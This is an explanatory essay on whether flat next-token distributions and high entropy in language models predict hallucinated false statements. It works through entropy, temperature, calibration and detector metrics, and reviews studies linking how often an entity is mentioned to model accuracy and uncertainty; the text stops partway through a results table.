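# Why flat next-token distributions should predict hallucination, and when they do not

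## What does it mean for a model's next-token distribution to be flat?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They write fluently, but some of what they write is false, such as a wrong birthday for a real person or the title of a book that nobody wrote. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. According to a common argument, the model's probabilities can help predict them. The model should put nearly all its probability on one continuation when a fact appeared often in the training text, and spread it over many when the fact was rare or absent. A spread-out distribution would then indicate that a false statement is likely.

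Part of the argument's appeal is practical, because a model already computes these probabilities for every word it produces. How informative they are depends on where they come from and how one measures their spread.

### From text to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Developers fix the list of tokens before training, often with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, many thousands of times over. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while an unusual surname stays in several pieces. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for the two models it describes. At every step, such a model assigns each of these tokens a probability of coming next, given the text so far.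 These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate the calculation with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first computes a score for each token, known as a logit, which can be any real number. In the example "all" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score u and divides by the total:

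p(token i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

The resulting probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get a distribution for the next position, repeating these steps to produce whole paragraphs.

The scores come from pre-training. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position they compare its distribution with the token that comes next. The penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit and a probability of 0.01 gives 6.6 bits. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower the average penalty. This favours true statements only to the extent that the training text is true. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, nothing in the procedure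 requires the generated text to be correct.

### Measuring how flat a distribution is

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) describes next-token distributions as "flat" or "peaked". A peaked distribution concentrates most of the probability on one token or a handful, while a flat one spreads it over many, sometimes hundreds of reasonable options.

Entropy puts a number on the difference. Its formula is

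H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Take four options with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The likely option contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or about 0.04 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.07. The total is about 0.24 bits. If all four options have probability 0.25, each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the total is 2 bits, the most that four options allow. The "thanks for" example comes to 1.75 bits, which makes it a fairly flat distribution. For a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens the ceiling is 17.6 bits.

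Entropy H can be easier to interpret as 2^H, the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. This number is 4 for the flat case above and about 1.2 for the peaked one. Some papers use natural logarithms instead of base 2, which changes only the unit of entropy.

Entropy describes the whole distribution before a token is picked. Many studies use a simpler quantity, the probability of the token the model produced, usually in the form −log p. Entropy is the average of −log p over many random draws from the distribution, but the two can differ on a single draw. The peaked distribution above will occasionally yield one of the options with probability 0.01, and that token will have a −log p of 6.6 bits although the entropy at that position is only 0.24 bits. An improbable token therefore doesn't prove that the distribution is flat. It is safer to infer a low token probability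 from a flat distribution, because when the probability is spread evenly over a hundred tokens, any token drawn will have a low probability.

Neither measure accounts for what the tokens mean, so some researchers prefer semantic entropy, which they compute after grouping answers that mean the same thing.

### Choosing a token

The same distribution can lead to different text, depending on the rule for picking a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. This hides flatness, because a token picked with 30% of the probability looks the same to the reader as one picked with 99%. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so a flat distribution leads to answers that vary across repeated runs.

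Both approaches have trouble with long texts. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which is similar to greedy decoding but looks for a continuation with high overall probability, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling produced gibberish. They traced the gibberish to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together have enough probability that sampling often picks one. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total.

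A more common adjustment is temperature, a number τ by which the software divides every score before applying the softmax. A τ below 1 widens the gaps between scores and makes the distribution more peaked, while a τ above 1 narrows them and flattens it. In practice, a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. With the four scores from the textbook example, the effect is as follows.

| Temperature τ | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" | Entropy (bits) |
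|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.00 |

The network and its scores are the same in every row, so an entropy figure means little without the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the distribution more peaked without adding information to the model.

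### From tokens to sentences

A factual claim usually takes a whole sentence, so scoring it requires combining the numbers for many tokens. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the sentence, but the product shrinks with every added token, so longer sentences tend to score lower. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), an early study of hallucination detection, instead computes four scores for each sentence: the average and maximum of −log p over its tokens, and the average and maximum of the entropy.

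Averaging over a sentence's tokens can hide a single doubtful detail that the maximum would show. Take an invented sentence, "The bridge opened in 1931", and count each word as one token. Suppose the first four tokens each have probability 1/2 (1 bit) and the year has probability 1/32 (5 bits). The average is 1.8 bits and the maximum is 5. If the sentence continues for another fifteen tokens at 1 bit each, the average drops to 1.2 bits, although the year is as doubtful as before, and the maximum stays at 5. However, one unusual but harmless word is enough to raise the maximum.

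Names complicate this because they often span several tokens. In another of the textbook's examples, a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Once it has produced "Charles", the token "Darwin" is close to certain. Any uncertainty about the author would show up at the first name and be largely gone by the surname.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) uses versions of the same scores under other names. Its "mean token entropy" is the average entropy, and its "perplexity" is the exponential of the average −log p. It also applies such scores to single claims, using only the tokens that express the claim. Access can limit the use of all these scores, because companies that sell a model as an online service may reveal only part of the distribution or none of it. The GPT-3 service that Manakul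 and colleagues used returned probabilities for only the top five tokens, so their entropy figures for that model leave out all lower-ranked tokens.

### What counts as a hallucination

Writers use "hallucination" in several senses, but here it means a plausible but false factual statement that a model generates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it similarly in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which opens with an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

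Under this definition, only the truth of the statement matters, so an error that the model picked up from a false web page is a hallucination, but a blind guess that happens to be right is not. Some researchers instead define hallucination as output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt, which would reverse both classifications.

Contradicting a supplied document is a separate problem, although the literature often calls it hallucination too. Suppose a model summarizes a company's annual report and describes a loss as a profit. The right answer was in the prompt, so it hardly matters how often the training text mentioned that company, and the argument about rare facts does little to explain the mistake. A summary can also be faithful to its source but false, if the source itself is mistaken.

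### Base models and post-trained models

The argument from flat distributions starts from pre-training. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it, but it may also write five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

The assistants that the public uses have gone through further training, called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of it. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model on requests paired with good responses, with the same −log p penalty as before. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two responses to a prompt is better, and the developers then train the model to favour the better kind. They often do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses instead of scoring predictions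 token by token.

A post-trained model still computes scores and passes them through a softmax. But its probabilities no longer estimate how ordinary text continues, because training has pushed them towards responses that people or automatic graders rate highly. A result for a base model may not hold for an assistant built from it, so it matters which one the researchers tested in each experiment.

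### How researchers score a detector

The simplest hallucination detectors score each statement, for example by its average entropy, and treat high scores as suspect. Researchers test them on statements already marked true or false. The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random false statement scores higher than a random true one. Suppose three false statements score 5, 3 and 2, and two true ones score 4 and 1. The false statement scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of one false and one true statement, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

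The other common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged statements that are false, and recall is the share of false statements that the detector flags. Lowering the flagging threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area summarizes precision across all levels of recall.

Unlike AUROC, the precision-recall area depends on how common errors are. At some threshold, a detector might flag 90% of false statements and 5% of true ones. If 500 of 1,000 statements are false, it flags 450 false and 25 true, a precision of 95%. If only 20 of the 1,000 are false, it flags 18 false and 49 true, and precision falls to 27%. Its AUROC stays the same because it still separates true from false equally well. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image-analysis software, reports a simulation with a rare target class in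 which AUROC was 0.95 while average precision, a standard estimate of the precision-recall area, was 0.32.

The score from random guessing also varies with the dataset, because a random detector's area under the precision-recall curve equals the share of errors in the data. In the test set of Manakul and colleagues, 1,392 of 1,908 sentences contained inaccuracies. Random guessing would score about 0.73 there, but the same score would be impressive on text where one sentence in fifty contained an error.

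*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the precision-recall area is not generally a better measure than AUROC when errors are rare, though many researchers believe it is. AUROC weights every mistake in the ranking equally, while the precision-recall area gives more weight to mistakes near the top. An editor who can check only the ten most suspect sentences has reason to care about the top of the list, but equal weights make more sense for comparing detectors with no particular use in mind.

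Both measures also depend on how the researchers sorted answers into right and wrong. Vashurin and colleagues complain that many papers grade answers on a continuous scale of quality and then pick an arbitrary cutoff, which makes their results hard to compare.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. Pre-training tends to encourage this. Calibration is distinct from a good AUROC, because halving every probability would ruin a model's calibration but leave the ranking of its answers, and therefore its AUROC, unchanged.

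## What is the argument, and what does each step assume?

In the SelfCheckGPT paper, Manakul and colleagues compare two unfinished sentences to explain why a model's probabilities should be related to whether its statements are true. The first is "Lionel Messi is a _". The pre-training text mentions Messi very often, so the model should have learned what he does and should put high probability on "footballer" and very little on other professions, such as "carpenter". The second is "John Smith is a _". The model has much less information about him, so its distribution may be flat, and the word it produces is likely to be false. Manakul and colleagues conclude that true sentences should tend to contain tokens with high probability and low entropy, while hallucinations should tend to come from positions where the distribution is flat.

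Later papers often shorten this to a single intuition. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, describes a model that produces a token at high entropy as possibly "guessing". The full argument has four steps:

1. If the training text mentions something often, the model learns facts about it.
2. Where the model has learned a fact, its next-token distribution is peaked. Where it has not, the distribution is flat.
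3. A token drawn from a flat distribution is probably false.
4. High uncertainty is therefore a sign of a false statement.

### Earlier work on uncertainty and error

The idea predates chatbots, and Manakul and colleagues cite two earlier studies of it. In one, *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) studied machine translation and speech recognition systems that produce text token by token. They trained several copies of each system from different random starting points, averaged the copies' predictions, and tested whether uncertainty could locate wrong words in transcripts. On recordings of meetings, where 41% of the tokens were wrong, entropy reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.72 and the probability of the chosen token reached 0.75. They attribute the small gap to the fact that entropy relates to the chance of some error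 at a position, while the token's probability relates to the chance that this particular token is an error.

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, connected entropy to hallucination directly. Their models wrote captions for images and sentences from tables, and they counted anything the image or table did not support as hallucination. They noted that if a model samples each token at random from its distribution, the chance of a hallucination at a given position is the total probability of all the tokens that would be false there.

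They then split the entropy into a part from suitable tokens and a part from false ones. Only the second part bears on hallucination, and the total can be high when there are many suitable ways to continue. So they wrote that "no monotonic relationship can be derived" between entropy and hallucination, and tested the link instead. For four captioning models, they checked by hand whether the verbs fitted the images. At the lowest entropies, between 0% and 3% of the verbs did not fit, against 22% to 44% at the highest. They also warned that a very confident model can still hallucinate.

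### From mentions to peaks

The link between mentions and knowledge has some theoretical support. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found a statistical reason for models to get arbitrary facts wrong when the training text states them only once, but no such reason for facts that the text repeats. However, this result depends on how often the text states the fact, not how often it mentions the name. Newspapers may mention a referee every weekend without giving her birthplace. Models also learn falsehoods from repetition, so a popular misconception can produce a peak at the wrong answer. A common name like "John Smith" can produce a flat distribution for a separate reason, which is that it belongs to many people.

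The argument assumes that a lack of knowledge always flattens the distribution, which is less obvious. Malinin and Gales found an exception when they gave French sentences to a system trained to translate English into German. The system often copied the French into its output with high confidence. When they used entropy to tell the French from ordinary English, the AUROC was below 0.3, worse than guessing, because the system was usually more certain about the French.

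An example from Xiao and Wang suggests why this can happen. Suppose three copies of a model each give a probability of 0.98 to a different token. If only one of the tokens can be true, at least two copies are confidently wrong. Their disagreement shows that the training data did not settle the question, but anyone with only one copy to look at, such as the user of an ordinary chatbot, would see a sharp peak. In the captioning experiments, disagreement among copies correlated with hallucination at 0.27 to 0.36, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 for the average entropy of the individual copies.

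In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) treat repetition and hallucination as fallback behaviours, which models show when they can't recall the facts they need. They suggest that once a model has started such a behaviour, it may give the next token a very high score, so the final probabilities show no sign of the missing knowledge.

### Two claims in one

The conclusion that uncertainty is a sign of falsehood combines two claims. The first is that most statements produced from flat distributions are false, and the second is that most false statements come from flat distributions. Manakul and colleagues assert both within a few sentences, and later writers use one or the other. According to *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, uncertainty-based methods flag low-confidence outputs as potential hallucinations, which relies on the first claim. *Medical Hallucinations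 in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes the same methods as assuming that hallucinations occur when a model lacks confidence, which is the second claim.

Neither claim follows from the other. Suppose a model makes 1,000 factual statements, with these invented counts:

| Distribution | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Peaked | 180 | 720 | 900 |

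Here, 95% of the statements from flat distributions are false, but they make up only 95 of the 275 false statements, or 35%. A detector that flags flat distributions would therefore have high precision but low recall, and one in five of the statements it left unflagged would be false.

The opposite can also happen. If 500 of the 1,000 statements came from flat distributions, and 25 of those were the only false ones, then flagging flat distributions would catch every falsehood, but 95% of the flagged statements would be true.

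### Why sampling from a flat distribution leads to errors

There is a simple proof that flat implies probably wrong, under two conditions. Exactly one of the possible tokens must be true, and the software must sample at temperature 1. Call the true token t. The software draws it with the probability that the model gave it, p(t), which can't exceed the largest probability in the distribution, max p. Therefore

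P(error) = 1 − p(t) ≥ 1 − max p

Suppose the model considers 20 professions equally likely for John Smith. Each has probability 0.05, so the chance of error is 95% if his real profession is among the 20 and 100% if it is not.

When no token has much probability, sampling will rarely pick the correct one, whichever it is. The proof doesn't assume that the model is calibrated or even well trained. Kalai and colleagues obtain a similar result by a different method. Their general lower bound on a base model's error rate includes a term for miscalibration, which drops out when each prompt has exactly one correct response.

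The proof depends on the largest probability, whereas many detectors use entropy. Fano's inequality connects the two, and is one of several such bounds that *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) lists. If M is the number of options and ε stands for 1 − max p, then

H ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1)

where h(ε) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities ε and 1 − ε. With 20 options, an entropy of 4.32 bits is the maximum, and it forces ε up to 0.95. With a full vocabulary, entropy guarantees much less. Take the 201,088 tokens of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, give one token a probability of 0.75, and spread the rest evenly over all the others. The entropy is 5.2 bits, higher than for the 20 professions, but the guaranteed error rate is only 25%.

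Temperature matters as well, because the proof applies to the distribution the software samples from. In the textbook example with four options, the top one has probability 0.44 at temperature 1 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. If exactly one option were true, the guaranteed minimum error rate would fall from 56% to 5%, but the actual error rate could still be far higher.

### Why a peak needs calibration

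There is no matching proof that peaked distributions have low error rates. Suppose a model gives one profession a probability of 0.9 and each of ten others 0.01. The inequality puts the error rate at 10% or more but sets no upper limit. If one of the ten is the true profession, sampling gives a false answer 99% of the time, and greedy decoding always does.

Anyone who infers truth from the peak must therefore assume that the model is calibrated. Greedy decoding then has an error rate of 10%. Sampling does worse, because it sometimes passes over the best option. It is right when the token it draws is also the true one, which happens with probability

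0.9² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.811

so its error rate is about 19%. In general, a calibrated model is right with probability max p under greedy decoding and Σ p² under sampling, and the second number is never larger than the first.

The same arithmetic applies in psychology experiments where people choose between two buttons. If one button pays out on 70% of trials and the other on 30%, always pressing the better one wins 70% of the time. People who press each button in proportion to its payouts win only 58% of the time, as *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* explains. Ivgi and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in a language model. When they asked Pythia-12B, an open base model, for lists of well-known facts, raising the temperature reduced repetition but produced fewer correct answers and more hallucinations.

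For greedy decoding, the argument has to assume calibration even when the distribution is flat. Dividing all of a model's scores by 10 would flatten its distributions without changing the top token, so its greedy answers would be as accurate as before. A model could in principle give its top profession a probability of 0.051 every time and be right every time. The two examples compare as follows, assuming that exactly one option is true.

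| Distribution | Sampling, no calibration assumed | Greedy, no calibration assumed | Sampling, calibrated | Greedy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 options at 0.05 | at least 95% error | 0–100% | 95% | 95% |
| One at 0.9, ten at 0.01 | at least 10% error | 0–100% | 19% | 10% |

For greedy decoding, only the top option has to be calibrated. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) therefore defines a separate calibration error for greedy decoding, based on the gap between the model's probability for its top answer and that answer's true probability.

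The proof for sampling doesn't cover the passages tested in SelfCheckGPT, because Manakul and colleagues generated them at temperature zero with beam search. Their experiments found that uncertain sentences were false more often, but that result depended on how well GPT-3's probabilities tracked the truth, which no inequality guarantees.

### One true continuation

The argument so far assumes that only one continuation is true. Kalai and colleagues make this explicit in their model of arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer and one way of writing it. Their birthday question nearly meets this condition because it specifies two digits for the day and two for the month.

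Ordinary sentences rarely meet the assumption that only one next token is true. After "John Smith is a", the next word could be "retired" or "British" as well as a profession, and several of these could be true at once. The chance of error under sampling is then one minus the combined probability of the true tokens. If 15 of 20 equally likely words would make the sentence true, the error rate is 25%, whereas the formula for a single true token would give 95% for the same flat distribution.

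Malinin and Gales studied two tasks that differ in this way. A recording has only one correct transcription, but a sentence has many good translations. On a scale where 0% is uninformative and 100% is perfect, their best uncertainty measure scored 66% to 72% at identifying poor outputs in speech recognition, but only 39% to 46% in translation. Part of the gap comes from grading, because the automatic score penalizes good translations that use different words from the reference. The task also matters, because the tokens a translation system did not choose may have been equally acceptable.

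*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) distinguishes three reasons why a next-token distribution might be flat. When a model is writing a biography, several types of claim might come next, such as the person's field of study or year of graduation. The same claim might also be worded in several ways. Or, with the type of claim and the wording fixed, several answers might be fairly probable, such as different graduation years. Only this third kind of uncertainty bears on whether the claim is true.

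They isolate it with a ratio called claim-conditioned probability. The numerator is the total probability of the alternatives that mean the same as the chosen word. The denominator is the total for all alternatives that make the same type of claim, whether or not they agree with it. Suppose that after "John Smith is a" the model gives 0.30 to "doctor", 0.20 to "physician", 0.10 to "lawyer" and 0.40 to "retired", and the software picks "doctor". The entropy is 1.85 bits, close to the 2-bit maximum for four options. But "physician" agrees with "doctor", and "retired" is a different type of claim, so the ratio is 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83.

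Fadeeva and colleagues sort the alternatives with a separate model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It isn't always clear whether "John Smith is a doctor" contradicts "John Smith is a lawyer", since he could be both.

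## Do models know less, and show more uncertainty, about rarely mentioned entities?

Models know less about rarely mentioned entities. Researchers have shown this by counting mentions in open training corpora and, in one case, by deleting documents and retraining a model. Less evidence shows that next-token distributions are also flatter for these entities. Few studies compare frequency with uncertainty, and their measures of uncertainty are only loosely related to entropy.

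### Frequency and accuracy

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues compared how accurately models answered trivia questions with how many relevant documents were in their training data. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Smaller BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo family showed the same trend.

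Even so, BLOOM got a quarter of the rare facts right and missed nearly 45% of the common ones. The counts are also rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. They discarded every question with no matching documents because they suspected software errors, so their results don't cover facts absent from the training text.

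Models' lower accuracy on rare facts is probably not due to badly worded or ambiguous questions. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the reverse of the trend for models. But finding an answer on a page is a different task from remembering it, so the rare questions could still be harder to answer from memory.

To test whether having fewer relevant documents causes lower accuracy, researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus, and chose 100 questions from each frequency band. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few, so accuracy could not fall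 much there. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain part of the drop.

Accuracy seems to depend on text that connects the question's entity to the answer's. Among questions for which fewer than five documents mention both, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents that mention the question's entity, or with the number that mention the answer's.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Models answered more accurately about popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and larger models improved mainly on those subjects.

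Kandpal and colleagues also found that larger models learn more rare facts, but that the improvement with size is slow. Extrapolating from the BLOOM family, they estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to reach good accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Training methods have changed since, so the estimate may be far off, but recent models still leave out a lot. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models to state what they knew about 500 random Wikipedia subjects, most of them probably fairly obscure. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, stated 26% of the facts in a set of reference documents, and no model stated more than 35%, though the models may know more than they stated.

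### Frequency during pre-training

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tracked the same relationship over the course of training. They used OLMo-7B, whose developers published its training corpus, Dolma, and many checkpoints (snapshots of the model saved during training). They tested the checkpoints on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that mention both the subject and the object of each fact.

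After 50,000 training steps, or about 209 billion tokens, the model answered roughly 80% of the English questions correctly. It improved little over the next 350,000 steps. Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was weak after 10,000 steps, but it was 0.95 after 30,000 and 0.93 after 400,000.

This high correlation describes averages, and predicting whether the model will recall a particular fact is much harder. Liu and colleagues tested a simple rule, which predicts that the model will recall a fact if the fact's count reaches a threshold, and chose the best threshold for each language. In English the threshold was 108 documents, and the rule was right 82% of the time. The model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate. In nearly all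 of the rule's roughly 215 mistakes, the model failed to recall a fact that had reached the threshold. In only 7 did it recall a fact below the threshold.

Other languages had many more exceptions of the opposite kind, in which the model recalled facts whose counts fell below the threshold. There were 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues argue that the model learned most of these facts from English text, where they appear often, so a fact can be rare in the language of the question but common in the training data.

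They graded the whole answer instead of its first token, because "Antwerp" and "Antananarivo" both begin with the token "Ant". First-token entropy can mislead for the same reason, since a model could put nearly all its probability on "Ant" without favouring either city.

### Measuring exposure

Most companies don't publish their training data, so researchers often use other sources to estimate how often a model saw an entity in training, and some of these are poor substitutes. Several earlier studies treated an entity as rare if it had few entries in Wikidata. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, checked this by searching all 11 terabytes of Dolma for the names of Wikidata entities. On a log scale, the correlation between the two counts was 0.29, so the Wikidata counts account for only about 8% of the variation in the Dolma counts.

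Direct counts can also be wrong, because a text search can't distinguish between people named John Smith, and a short name such as "us" for the United States also matches the pronoun. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous names before counting mentions of 2,000 entities in the training data of OLMo 3, a later version of the model.

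They compared these counts with Wikipedia page views, the popularity measure used in PopQA. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 across five types of entity, such as people and places, but it was only 0.10 among the 200 least mentioned entities of each type and 0.41 among the 200 most mentioned. The sample left out the entities in between, which probably inflates the overall correlation, and correlations within a narrow range tend to be low anyway. Page views seem good enough to separate famous entities from obscure ones, but of little use for ranking the obscure ones.

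Counts from another training corpus are a safer substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five corpora, including Wikipedia and several collections of web text. Rank correlations between the corpora's counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

Counting how often each entity appears doesn't fully describe a model's exposure to a fact, because the order in which the entities appear also matters. He et al. found that OLMo2-13B confirmed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. They tested the larger OLMo2-32B on about 1,000 married couples in which one spouse appeared at least 100,000 times in the Dolma corpus and the other fewer than 1,000 times. The model confirmed 71% of the marriages when the question named the famous spouse first, and 45% when the famous spouse came second. When both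 spouses were famous, the order made no significant difference. All these statements were true, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, but a bias towards "yes" can't explain why the order mattered.

### Frequency and uncertainty

In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared popularity with uncertainty while building a hallucination detector. They had Qwen3-14B, a chat model from Alibaba, write biographies with greedy decoding, and used another model to split each biography into claims. They then sampled 20 more responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and had a model judge whether each response supported a given claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. A claim's uncertainty score is the number of responses that contradicted it divided by the number that either supported or contradicted it. If 4 responses support a birth year, 12 contradict it and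 4 do not mention it, the score is 12 / 16, or 0.75.

As the argument predicts, the model's claims about less popular people were more uncertain. In the detector's training data, their average uncertainty score was 0.48 for people with fewer than 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month, about three times the 0.16 for people with more than 100,000.

The score is fairly directly related to flatness, because sampled answers differ only if the model spreads its probability over more than one answer. The score is roughly one minus the probability that a sampled answer agrees with the original, so the two averages correspond to probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.84. The average of 0.48 for obscure people more likely reflects a mixture of stable and unstable claims than a score near 0.48 on every claim, since most scores across the whole dataset were close to 0 or 1.

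The scores were also somewhat related to truth. Human annotators checked 2,000 claims from the wider dataset, which included trivia and explanatory questions. They judged 6% of the claims in the lowest uncertainty band to be false, compared with 88% in the highest. However, the score can't reveal a false claim that the model repeats in every response.

We can't infer from this that token entropy also triples for obscure people. When Zhang and colleagues averaged token entropy over each claim and used it to pick out claims with scores of at least 0.5, the AUROC was only 0.60. Entropy at a token also reflects choices of wording and topic, which the judge ignores if the meaning stays the same.

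The comparison of popularity levels is also coarse. People with 9,000 page views a month count as obscure, and page views are a weak guide to exposure among the least mentioned entities. The gap disappears in the test set, where the averages are 0.29 for the most popular people and 0.31 for the least popular. Zhang and colleagues say this is because they balanced the test set across levels of uncertainty, which would remove the gap even if it was large in the original data.

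### What counts add to a model's probabilities

If a model's probabilities fully reflected how often it had seen a fact, frequency counts would add nothing to a detector that already used those probabilities. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They used RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open models with a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, and counted how often strings of one to five tokens from each question occur in that corpus. They also counted strings from the model's answers.

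The question counts alone predicted errors on trivia questions with an AUROC of about 0.6, but they had no measurable relationship to errors on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. The average log-probability of the answer predicted errors better than the counts did on all three datasets.

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues trained small decision trees to classify answers as right or wrong, on data where half the answers were wrong. Adding the extra features to the answer's log-probability raised accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1% on the trivia dataset TriviaQA and from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA.

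The largest gain was on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%. But these figures varied by six to eight points between runs, and part of the gain came from a formatting fault. The model sometimes wrote "Q:" instead of an answer, and the counts made those cases easy to spot. The extra features also included the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not account for the whole improvement on any dataset.

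These results are weak evidence against a link between exposure and error, because the count of a string is a poor measure of exposure to a fact. For example, a question about who was responsible for the Communist Manifesto, "published on Feb 21, 1848", contains the string "on Feb 21", which occurs in thousands of unrelated documents. And 44% of the five-token strings in the NQ-Open questions never occur in the corpus, although the model may have been trained on the same facts in other words.

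### Retrieval for rare entities

Retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt, offer a less direct test. Some search only when the model appears uncertain. If models are reliably more uncertain about rare entities, these systems should search more often when asked about them, and their answers should improve.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two such systems with its own. FLARE searches when the model produces tokens with low probability. DRAGIN uses a score that combines entropy with other internal signals. QuCo-RAG ignores the model's probabilities and relies on OLMo 2's training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens. It searches before answering if the entities in the question appear there fewer than 1,000 times on average. It searches again, and rewrites the sentence, if the model links two entities that never appear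 near each other in the corpus.

They tested all three with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on 1,000 questions that take several steps to answer, such as "Who is the mother of the director of film Polish-Russian War?" The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, with the average number of searches per question in brackets.

| Average mentions of the question's entities | Questions | No retrieval | QuCo-RAG | FLARE | DRAGIN |
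|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 12.8 | 22.8 (2.25) | 11.1 (0.97) | 12.2 (1.26) |
| 1–10 | 117 | 11.1 | 28.2 (2.41) | 13.7 (0.87) | 13.7 (1.31) |
| 11–50 | 119 | 13.4 | 26.9 (2.67) | 17.6 (0.84) | 15.1 (1.32) |
| 51–100 | 66 | 27.3 | 34.8 (2.91) | 25.8 (1.17) | 36.4 (1.18) |
| 101–500 | 198 | 23.2 | 32.8 (2.76) | 28.3 (0.97) | 23.7 (1.29) |
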